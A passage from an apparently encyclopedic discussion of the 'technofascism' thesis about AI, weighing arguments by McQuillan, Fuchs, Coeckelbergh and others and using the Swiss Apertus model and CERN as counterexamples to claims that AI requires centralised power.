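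Apertus, a large language model built in Switzerland, is a counterexample to the claim that such models need a dictatorship or a private monopoly. Switzerland is a federal democracy that votes on national questions several times a year. Apertus doesn't show that AI can do without central direction, because a single project chose the data and ran the training on one very expensive machine. But directing a project centrally, as an observatory does when it decides where to point its telescope, is different from holding central power over a society.

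A defender of the requirement claim could reply that Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared, and that only the strongest systems matter politically. Those systems need far more chips, electricity and money, so very few organisations can build them, but this shows only that they require large organisations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a collider that cost several billion dollars, and each of its member states has one vote on its council. This example shows that democratic control of very expensive research is possible, but no group of democracies has built one of the strongest AI models this way, so the approach is untested for AI.

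Concentrating AI in a few data centres could still give it an authoritarian tendency. A government can take over a handful of data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones, just as Hitler could take over a few radio transmitters more easily than the newspapers. Publishing a model such as Apertus reduces this danger but introduces another, since a secret police force can download it as easily as a school can.

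### AI in general, or AI as companies sell it now

One of the two main objections to the technofascism thesis is that AI's resemblance to fascism doesn't show that AI causes it. AI systems and fascist states may both sort people into categories because both inherited the practice from older bureaucracies. If so, removing AI would leave the bureaucracy in place and might not make fascism less likely.

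The other objection is that "AI" refers to many different technologies. McQuillan applies his criticism to everything built on neural networks, including systems that predict the shapes of proteins. But his main complaint is that people can't find out why a machine judged them, and predicting a protein's shape doesn't involve judging anyone. A criticism that is true of software that scores benefit claimants may not be true of software that translates a letter from a hospital.

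Fuchs, though sympathetic to much of the technofascism thesis, also rejects the idea that a medium can be fascist by nature. In 1970 the German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger expected decentralised media, in which every receiver could also transmit, to be democratic and socialist. The internet has these features, yet neo-Nazis were using it by the 1990s. Fuchs lists Coeckelbergh's "technofascism" among the concepts that stress technology, and warns that reducing fascism to systems neglects what fascists do. But he doesn't conclude that media are neutral, because a society's conflicts also shape the design of its media.

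Proponents answer that they mean AI as companies build and sell it now, not every possible use of neural networks. McQuillan calls this the AI "apparatus", meaning the technology together with the institutions, investors and ways of thinking around it. He says that AI came from the same economic forces that produced the 2008 financial crash, not from the future or from one scientist's brain. He also quotes the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. On this view, the possibility of building a fairer model does not excuse one that left parents in debt to the tax office.

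This is a good answer to the objection about many devices, because people do meet AI through particular companies and offices. But it changes the claim to a charge against an industry at a particular time, and new laws or new owners could change that industry while the mathematics stayed the same. The industry also includes Apertus and the hospital's translation software, so if the purpose of a system is what it does, a fair account has to include the letters it translates as well as the people it wrongly accuses.

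McQuillan also partly answers the objection about causes by describing how opaque software could lead to unjust decisions. Researchers could test this by introducing such software in randomly chosen benefit offices and comparing wrongful refusals and successful appeals there with those in other offices. A rise in wrongful refusals would be a good reason to restrict the software, but it wouldn't be evidence of fascism under Fuchs's definition, which requires terror, or McQuillan's, which requires a wish to remake the world through violence.

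McQuillan also says that language models can't really do or improve anybody's job, which many programmers who use them daily would dispute. His political argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a model that works well is more useful to an office that wants to sort people, and probably harder for anyone else to refuse.

McQuillan wants assemblies of workers and residents to decide which technologies they accept, and Coeckelbergh calls for systemic changes in how societies develop and govern technology. People could support both remedies without thinking that AI is fascist. Mühlhoff would say that avoiding the word risks reacting too late. Shekhovtsov replies that the wrong word can also weaken resistance, because people may misunderstand what they are facing. For example, someone watching for a single leader and a mass party could miss a company that quietly cuts off people who are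 no longer useful to it.
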